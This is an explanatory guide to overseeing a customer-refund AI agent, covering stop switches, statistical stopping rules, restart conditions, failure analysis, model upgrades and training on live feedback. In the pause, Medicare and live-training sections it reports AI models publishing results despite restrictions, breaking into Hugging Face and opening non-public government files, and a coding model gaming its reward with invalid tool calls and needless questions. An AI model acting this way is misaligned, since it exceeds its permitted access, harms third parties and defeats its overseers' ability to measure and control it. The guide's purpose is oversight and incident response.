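The head of support can stop the agent, and a shift supervisor can do so when she is away. Neither needs permission from the product owner, whose adoption target is a reason to keep the agent running. They also shouldn't need the engineer, who works on the agent only a few days a month, so support staff must be able to use the switch themselves. Nobody may be there to use it at three in the morning, so for critical events the software should stop the agent automatically and then phone whoever is on call.

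ASD (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate on agents for cyber defence, recommends being able to interrupt or halt an agent and to reverse its actions where necessary. The shop can rarely reverse a payment, so stopping the agent quickly matters more. Staff should practise halting it and time how long refunds take to stop. At 1,000 refunds a day, a ten-minute delay lets about seven more through. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 took about 24 hours.

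The shop should also test the agent with its refund tool switched off. Without the tool, the agent may still promise hundreds of refunds it can't issue. Its instructions should say that an employee will confirm the refund when the tool is off, and the release tests should check that the agent follows them.

Pausing or rolling back the agent also affects conversations in progress. If each lasts ten minutes, about 14 are open at any moment. The software should let payments it has already sent finish, block new ones, and list every open conversation with its last completed step. If a refund timed out, staff can use the request key to check with the payment provider whether the money moved.

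### A stopping rule for wrong refunds

An agent that averages the permitted ten wrong refunds a day will exceed ten on some days by chance. A rule that stopped the agent whenever the count reached 11 would stop it on about four days in ten, even if nothing had changed.

If wrong refunds are independent of each other, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k wrong refunds in a day is

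P(k) = e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

The chances for 20 and above add up to 0.345%, so an agent exactly at its limit would reach 20 about once in 290 days. The table compares this trigger with a lower and a higher one.

| Wrong refunds in a day that trigger a stop | False alarms if the average is still 10 | Chance of a stop each day if the average has doubled to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Once in 37 days | 78% |
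| 20 | Once in 290 days | 53% |
| 23 | Once in about 3,400 days | 28% |

Twenty is a defensible choice. It causes about one unnecessary pause a year and has a 78% chance of catching a doubling within two days. Staff who saw a false alarm every five weeks might start to ignore the alarms. But the rule is slow to catch smaller increases. If the average rose to 15, the count would reach 20 on only about one day in eight. A second trigger at 95 in a week would catch that increase in about 85% of weeks and would go off by chance less than once in five years.

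Reconciliation, the shop's nightly comparison of promises, refunds and payments, will miss some wrong refunds, because a refund to an impostor matches all the records. The calculation assumes that it finds them all. If reconciliation and the flagged reviews together find 80%, the shop will see eight wrong refunds on an average day, and a trigger of 20 will catch a doubling of wrong refunds on only 19% of days. The shop should then lower the trigger to 17, which an agent at its limit would reach about once in 270 days.

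Wrong refunds may also not be independent. One fraudster might make several claims, or one wrong price might affect everyone who bought the same chair. If wrong refunds always came in pairs, an agent at its limit would reach 20 about once a month. These alarms would still be useful, because the shop wants to know about a shared cause. The trigger has to change with traffic. If conversations doubled to 4,000 a day after Christmas, an agent at its limit would average 20 wrong refunds a day, and the equivalent trigger would be about 34.

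A single critical event should stop the agent. For example, the refund tool is meant to reject every payment that lacks an identity check, so if one gets through, the safeguard has failed, possibly for all of that day's refunds. Waiting for a second case would add little evidence, and another customer could lose money. If the report turns out to be mistaken, the shop has lost only the hour or two it took to check.

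### Choosing a response

Stopping the agent completely is the safest response to a fault, but it also does the most harm to customers who had no problem.

| Response | When it fits | What it costs customers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool | The fault involves one kind of action, such as payments | They wait for refunds, but the agent still answers questions and looks up orders |
| Require approval for every refund | People can recognise the mistake and there are enough of them | They wait behind nearly 1,000 extra reviews a day |
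| Reduce traffic | Staff or a sound earlier version can take the rest | Those sent to staff wait longer, and those who still reach the agent face the fault |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The trouble began with a recent change | Faults that the newer version had fixed return |
| Stop the agent | A safeguard has failed, or nobody knows how far the fault extends | All 2,000 a day depend on six employees, who can handle about 180 cases |

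When the count reaches 20, removing the refund tool is usually the best first step. A half-day pause adds little to the wait customers already expect, and staff can use that time to read the 20 cases. If they find only unrelated, ordinary mistakes, the shop can switch the tool back on with the $125 approval limit that its formula gives for a doubled error rate.

Removing the tool doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. To help them, the shop has to roll back the agent or send its refusals to a person.

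This shop can't sustain requiring approval for everything, even though that sounds like a moderate response. After handling the day's escalated cases, the six employees have about four hours left between them, enough for about 60 reviews.

A rollback works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. If a delivery company has changed its date format, version 40 of the agent will misread the dates just as version 41 does. The shop also has to keep the current returns policy when it restores the old instructions. Otherwise the agent might go back to refusing customers who reported the damage within 30 days but asked for the refund later. The old version may also depend on a model that its provider has since withdrawn.

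### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused and restarted one of its own models. Employees had limited, monitored access to the model, which was built to work by itself for long periods. It behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its benchmark results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model published them there despite restrictions meant to prevent it.

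OpenAI paused internal use, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even when each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. In July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

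This supports starting with limited access and being ready to withdraw it. But it is OpenAI's own account, and it leaves out the number of incidents, the length of the pause and the share of actions the monitor missed. The severity ratings are also open to question. One "low-severity" miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. The refund shop should rate such a near miss by the damage it could have done. If the agent tries to pay $6,400 for a $64 lamp, that is a serious fault even if the payment times out.

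The pause covered employees' use of one model, but OpenAI also runs models in training and tests. In July, models in a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI later said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". People who notice a warning sign need to know whether they may stop the system themselves, and whom to call if they may not. The shop's switch must also stop the agent everywhere it runs, including any copy that answers email.

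### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

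OpenAI discovered the access only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, 54 days after the access, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The government's systems had also failed to detect it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

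OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber-security officials nine days after the email, Information Age reports.

The shop's notification list should therefore give the names and phone numbers of people who will answer, and require them to acknowledge each notice. If the payment provider's fraud team hasn't replied within an hour, somebody calls the next number. The list should also say who sends each notice and by when, so nobody has to work that out during an incident.

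A first notice may also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to the later statement in IT-Online, the model retrieved credentials, among other things. An early notice should separate what the company has confirmed from what it is still checking, and somebody has to send corrections.

OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company "should have handled our response better", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he also called the response not good enough. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that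 this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 29 days, though the claim is the company's own.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty or start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports a stronger requirement, that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. Information Age expects AI safety legislation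 in 2027.

Europe has a similar gap. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but they don't cover events like another OpenAI incident, which involved a German wiki, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### Conditions for restarting

One person can stop the refund agent on a suspicion, but restarting it requires evidence of what caused the fault. The engineer can show she has found the cause by making the fault appear and disappear on the test copy. If she can't, the shop should keep the affected tool off or have a person approve its use, because a fault that went away by itself may come back.

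The repaired agent then has to pass a new test based on the incident. One pass may prove little, because if the fault appeared in one trial in five, the unrepaired agent would pass 80% of the time. It would pass 14 trials in a row only about 4% of the time (0.8^14), so 14 passes are reasonable evidence that the repair worked. The shop also reruns its release tests, because the repair may have broken something else.

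The agent should return to limited traffic first. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises similar advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, which is to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. The shop might begin with 10% of conversations, or 200 a day, while staff or a sound earlier version handle the rest.

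At the permitted error rate, 200 conversations a day produce one wrong refund on average, and five or more would occur by chance about once in 270 days, so five is equivalent to the usual trigger. But if the error rate were still double the limit, the count would reach five on only about 5% of days. A few days below the trigger at 10% can rule out a severe fault but not a moderate one, so an employee should check every refund before payment at this stage. Checking about 100 refunds a day takes nearly seven hours, so the support team would need some overtime.

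The engineer signs to confirm that she has found the cause, and the returns manager signs to confirm that the new test has the right answers. The head of support then decides whether to restart the agent. After a critical event, the director must also agree. The product owner can ask for a restart but can't approve one. The signed record lists the agent's version, its share of traffic, and the count at which staff will stop it again.

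## Turning evaluation results into changes

Few faults are serious enough to stop the agent. The rest build up in test scores, reviewers' notes and closed support cases until somebody works out what to change. Many teams find that step harder than collecting the results, according to interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026).

### Results that nobody can use

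Between February and May 2025, the researchers spoke to 19 people who build products on language models, in firms ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. They identified ten evaluation practices. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with domain experts, 13 ran automated tests, and 12 began with "vibe checks", or informal trials judged by feel. Other practices were organisational, such as getting colleagues to agree on what to measure. Only six participants described keeping written records of their methods for later use.

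The participants also described five difficulties. Four were familiar from earlier research: agreeing on the aim, defining what good means, choosing a method, and coping with technical limits and a shortage of experts. The fifth was that 17 of the 19 participants had results but couldn't turn them into improvements.

Evaluation results are hard to turn into changes partly because feedback rarely points to a particular component. A young woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted this, but her reaction didn't tell them whether to change the instructions, the persona or the length of the replies. A low score can be just as unhelpful. If the score is for groundedness, meaning how well an answer rests on the documents the system retrieved, the problem could come from the prompt, the retrieval or the model. One participant asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another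 had asked whether her company would withdraw the product if the score was bad, and nobody answered.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three strategies, based on related research and on teams that coped better. The first is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice, and what it could adjust. For the refund agent's policy look-up, the team might write that the look-up could return the wrong clause, that the returns manager would notice this in sampled refusals, and that the engineer could change the search. The second strategy is to keep a shared log of observations, discuss it for half an hour a week, and ask experts to explain why an output is wrong. The third is to change one thing at a time and record the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change.

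The interviews are better evidence that the problem exists than that these remedies work. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the participants were probably more interested in evaluation than most. They described their own habits, and nobody measured whether the strategies worked. Some participants whose habits illustrate the strategies also complained about the problem. One said his team often threw everything out and started again when it couldn't isolate a problem.

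### Reading, grouping and ranking failures

Husain and Shankar recommend that a domain expert note the first thing that went wrong in each transcript, then group similar notes and count each group. The expert keeps reviewing transcripts until new ones reveal no new kinds of failure.

The first error matters most because it often causes the others. Suppose the order look-up returns no delivery date. The agent counts from the purchase date, decides that the 30 days have run out, refuses a valid claim and sends an email saying the deadline has passed. An engineer who started with the email might spend a day rewording it, when adding the delivery date would correct both the refusal and the email.

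Once a person has read 30 to 50 transcripts, a language model can help with the grouping, but a person has to check its groups. Husain and Shankar give the example of a model that files complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, so the team never notices that customers keep complaining about slow replies. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the groups as a person annotates and chooses which transcripts to read next. This should help the shop find new kinds of failure, but it shouldn't use those transcripts to estimate how common each kind is, because if the tool looks for unusual cases, they will seem more common than they are.

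To make its own count, the shop randomly picks 100 of last month's conversations that its graders marked as failures. The returns manager and the engineer group them by the first thing that went wrong in each.

| Cause | Failures | Average cost | Total cost | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is unclear | 25 | $30 | $750 | Product owner |
| The model misread something | 20 | $10 | $200 | Engineer |
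| Order data is missing | 40 | $2 | $80 | Engineer |
| The grader was wrong | 15 | $0 | $0 | Engineer, with the returns manager |

Failures take up staff time and can cause losses for the shop or the customer. When order data is missing, an employee usually finds it in four minutes. A misreading takes about 20 minutes to correct. When the policy is unclear, the agent may refuse a valid claim or pay an invalid one, and often nobody corrects the mistake. A grader error doesn't harm the customer because the agent was right, but the shop still has to fix the grader before it can trust the next score.

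Missing order data is the most common cause, but unclear policy accounts for almost three-quarters of the cost. Unclear policy remains the most expensive cause even if the figures are imprecise. With a sample of 100, the true number of policy failures could be between about 18 and 34 per 100, which would cost $530 to $1,030, while misreadings would cost at most about $290. The average policy failure would have to cost $8 instead of $30 for the two causes to cost the same.

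The engineer can't fix the policy because she doesn't know what the shop wants. Suppose 14 of the 25 cases involve customers who accepted a replacement and then asked for a refund as well, which the policy doesn't mention. If the product owner just reports these to engineering as wrong refunds, the engineer might tell the agent to refuse everyone who has had a replacement, and so set the shop's policy by accident. Instead, the product owner should get a decision from the returns manager, check it with whoever handles legal affairs, and have it added to the policy that the agent reads. Husain and Shankar say that many teams discover their model doesn't meet preferences nobody specified, and advise filling those gaps before building elaborate tests.

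The shop doesn't have to follow the ranking strictly. If adding one field to the order look-up would supply most of the missing data, the engineer can do it the same afternoon. Rare, severe faults don't belong in this table, because a sample of 100 failures may not contain a single leaked order history. The shop handles those under its severity levels, however few there are.

After a repair, the shop should compare the number of failures from each cause rather than their shares. If the clearer policy prevents 20 of the 25 policy failures, the share caused by missing order data will rise from 40% of 100 failures to 50% of 80, even though the number is still 40.

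### Finding the faulty component

The first visible error may still have several causes. Husain and Shankar suggest a transition failure matrix, a table that counts failures by the last step that went right and the first that went wrong. For one agent that answers questions by querying a database, the table showed 12 failures between writing a query and running it, but only two at another step. At the shop, the order look-up would stand out, because all 40 cases of missing data begin there and a dozen of the misreadings might too. The engineer would know from the table where to look, but she would still have to separate the two causes.

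The engineer starts by finding the simplest test that reproduces the failure. Husain and Shankar describe a shopping bot that gives the wrong returns policy in its fourth reply. She can ask the bot about the return window in a single message, and if the answer is still wrong, the earlier conversation didn't cause the error. According to *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a page on Husain's website, a test needs several turns only if the failure depends on the conversation's context. For such a failure, she can give the agent a real conversation up to just before the mistake and see what it does next.

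The product owner then changes one component at a time and replays the case. For example, if the agent refused a valid claim on an order that arrived in two parcels, she replays that case 20 times with each change, using the tool results the shop recorded.

| Change | Wrong refusals in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Add each parcel's delivery date to the order look-up | 1 |
| Rewrite the policy clause | 11 |
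| Use a newer model | 7 |

The missing delivery date is clearly the main cause. The newer model may help a little, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. If the engineer had changed only the model and run each version once, she could easily have seen the old one fail and the new one succeed, and thought she had solved the problem.

Changing one thing at a time can miss a fault with two causes. If the agent needs both the delivery date and a clearer clause, neither change alone will help much. The engineer can instead correct everything she suspects, then remove the corrections one by one. The failure should return when she removes one the agent needs.

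A team that has identified the faulty part of an agent may be able to fix it without changing the rest. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA improved an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. The team replaced the large model that decided where to send each question with one about a tenth of the size, trained for that task. NVIDIA reports that the smaller model chose correctly 96% of the time and cut the delay by 70%.

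### Keeping a repaired fault repaired

Each repaired failure should become a regression test, a task that the shop reruns after every change to check that the agent still gets it right. The returns manager removes the customer's personal details, writes down the right outcome, and adds the case to the set. For the replacement customers, the shop should keep several cases with different products and wording, plus one where a refund is correct, because an engineer who has only one case might write a fix that works only for that case.

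Tasks from the shop's separate difficult set can also move to the regression set. Anthropic lets a task "graduate" this way once the agent gets good at it, but gives no rule for when. The shop could require 30 passes in 30 trials, because an agent with a 90% success rate would achieve that only about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

A large regression set will produce occasional failures even when a change has broken nothing. If the agent passes each of 200 tasks 99% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of passing them all in one run (0.99^200). The engineer can rerun each failed task ten times. At a 99% success rate, two or more of the ten reruns would fail by chance in only about one set in 230, so that result probably means the change has broken something. If she ignores a failed test because it passed on the second attempt, she may miss a fault that now affects half of the customers with similar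 requests.

### Changing the model

The shop will eventually have to replace its model even if the agent works well, because providers withdraw old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a contact-centre system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, reports that this has happened roughly every 12 months.

A team that misses the shutdown date may get no obvious warning. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source applications coped with model retirements. In 14 of 180 migrations that people had confirmed as genuine, the application failed silently. When the model was missing, its error handling returned an apology, an empty result or made-up data. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The same fault in the refund agent might send every customer an apology instead of a refund. A keyword search found descriptions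 of breakage in 48% of the code changes made after a model's shutdown and 29% of those made before it. The count is crude, but it supports switching early.

#### Why a better model can break a working agent

The engineer wrote the agent's instructions to suit the old model. Suppose the old model often skipped the policy look-up, so the engineer wrote "ALWAYS check the policy before replying". A newer model that follows instructions more literally might look up the policy even when a customer only says thank you. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* advises against judging a new model before adapting the prompt to it. The engineer can test the new model twice, first with the old instructions to see the effect of changing only the model, and then with revised instructions to see how well the new model can do.

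A higher average can also hide new failures. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares successive versions of commercial models on individual test questions. In all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark, the new version did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Suppose the shop's old model fails 25 of 500 ordinary requests and the new one fails 20. The new model may have fixed 15 of the old failures and added ten new ones. If all ten involve customers with two orders, the upgrade has made the agent worse for those customers. Running each task once may not reveal these changes. The paper cites earlier measurements on openly available models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed.

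The strictness of the grading can also change the verdict. On an instruction-following test, the latest upgrade lost 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under looser scoring. The shop should therefore grade each output as strictly as its recipient requires. A customer won't mind an extra sentence before the answer, but the refund tool may reject an amount written as "$64.00 USD" when it requires a number.

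#### What to test again

The regression set alone isn't enough, because a new model can affect almost every figure the shop relies on.

| What to rerun or measure again | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Regression tests, with several trials each | The new model may fail requests that the old one handled |
| The full release tests, including the 150 cases for a person | Models differ widely in how readily they escalate |
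| Support staff's labels for checking the model judge | The judge may miss different faults in the new model's replies |
| The share of refunds that are wrong | The $250 approval limit assumes it is 1% |
| Tool calls, response times and costs | The new model may reject old settings or take more steps |

An agent that keeps notes from one conversation to the next needs another check when its model is upgraded, because the new model has to work with notes the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the existing notes. If the agent has lost information, the team should find out whether the loss happened in writing, retrieving or reading the notes, and then choose a repair.

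*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure that the company Tursio developed. The team runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts for those that fail, and repeats this until they all pass. It then runs the regression tests, and if any fail, it adds tasks to the first set and starts again. Tursio says its first migration took a couple of months and that the procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks. But a team that keeps editing prompts until every test passes may fit them to those tests, so the shop should make its final check on tickets it hasn't used in the process.

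#### When old tests hide a new model's gains

Tests can also fail to show that a new model is better. Anthropic says the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because it had tested the model on writing code in a single attempt, which missed its gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built new tests in which the model worked as an agent, and these showed its abilities more clearly.

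This account comes from the company that sells Opus 4.5, and it includes no scores. Qodo also changed its tests only after a disappointing result, which could bias them. To reduce that risk, the shop can have the returns manager choose new tasks from live traffic without knowing which model handles them better, then run both models on those tasks.

The refund agent's ordinary tests could have the same weakness. If the old model passes 98% of them, a perfect replacement can gain only two percentage points. A better model might do much better on cases that the agent now hands to staff, such as an order with three parcels, one damaged and another missing. The shop's separate set of difficult tasks would show this. The shop could then decide whether to let the agent handle such cases, instead of paying for a model whose advantage it never uses.

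### Training on live work

Most of the repairs above leave the model itself alone. Some companies also retrain their models on what happens in live use.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the home-rental company Airbnb uses employees' feedback to improve a system that helps its customer-service staff. (The "agent" in the title is a human employee.) The system retrieves documents and suggests two replies to each customer's message. An employee says which reply is better, whether they would use it and why, and which documents were relevant. They also add any missing information. Airbnb uses these labels to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies.

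In the pilot, 40 US employees labelled more than 5,000 cases, each completing about 11 a day. Airbnb compared models trained on these labels with its original system and with models retrained on labels from its older process, in which people worked through logged and simulated conversations separately.

| Measure | Original | Older labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
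| Share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the documents cited by the model and by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Employees also adopted the suggested replies 4.5% more often, and the time to update the models fell from three months to weeks. But much of the improvement came from retraining rather than from live labels. On the first three measures in the table, retraining on the older labels alone produced between half and 70% of the gain. The comparison may also favour the live labels, because the test cases came from the same live process. Even after the improvement, the documents the model cited overlapped very little with those people cited.

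The type of label mattered too. When Airbnb trained the model only on which replies employees preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation overlap fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Adding a filter for replies that employees had adopted raised the overlap to 0.137, with helpfulness at 0.718. Employees may prefer a reply that reads well without checking its sources, but they have more reason to care whether it is right when they send it to a customer.

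The helpfulness score isn't fully independent of the training either, because it comes partly from a model that Airbnb trained on human preferences. This gives an advantage to a reply-writing model trained on preferences. In direct comparisons, which are stronger evidence, people preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. The pilot was short, covered only English-language support, and came from Airbnb's own staff. They acknowledge that constant labelling could tire employees.

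The refund shop can use one of Airbnb's findings without training a model. Reviewers agreed with employees' labels for missing information 76.5% of the time when employees recorded them during a case, and 63.9% of the time when they recorded them afterwards. Timing made little difference for the other labels. Maya should therefore note a missing delivery date while she still has the case open, but she can leave other labels until the queue is shorter.

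### How a model exploits the signal

Training on live signals is riskier when the model can influence the signal. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model to increase those rewards. It tests each new version for regressions before release, and the cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these figures.

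Composer also learned to avoid low rewards without doing better work. Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good coding agent should ask when a request is unclear, so any single question could look sensible. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward before that rate collapsed.

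Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder than simulated tests do, because people who need working code will object when they don't get it, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice and dislike. But a chart of editing rates, rather than user complaints, revealed the needless questions, and the refund agent's customers would have no reason to object if it paid them too much, which is one likely exploit. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o had the same weakness.

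A higher success rate can also come from attempting less. Cursor says an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, made 21% fewer suggestions after live training and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement was that they had fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

### Which tests to hold back

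A signal is a useful measure because it usually rises and falls with what the company cares about. Once a model trains on the signal, it can learn to raise it in ways unrelated to quality, and the company can no longer use the signal to tell whether the model has improved.

Suppose the shop trains its agent to reduce repeat contacts within two weeks. The agent now makes 84 wrong decisions a day, and half of the customers affected, 42, write again within two weeks. After training, only 21 do. The agent may have become more accurate, or it may still make 84 wrong decisions a day but have learned to tell customers that complaints take 15 working days, so that most of them wait more than two weeks before writing. The returns manager could find out which by grading a random sample of decisions, as long as nobody has used those grades to train the agent.

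The same thing can happen without any training. Suppose the engineer tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same 200 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 95%. The best of them will typically score about 97.5% by luck. If she chooses that version and reports its score, the agent will seem to have halved its errors. On a new set of tickets, it would probably score around 95% again.

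The shop should therefore keep some cases away from anyone who edits the agent and any process that trains it. It can choose them by date, as Airbnb did when it trained on the earlier 90% of its cases and tested on the latest 10%, which also showed whether the models could handle newer requests. The shop could use older tickets for repairs and regression tests, and last week's random sample for the final check. The engineer would see the overall score from that check and the number of failures in each category, but not the conversations.

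She will eventually need to read those conversations to fix the faults they reveal. After that, they can go into the regression set, and the shop needs new ones for the next check. With 2,000 conversations a day, the shop won't run out of cases, but the returns manager has to decide the right answer to each one. At three minutes each, replacing 200 takes ten hours of the manager's time.
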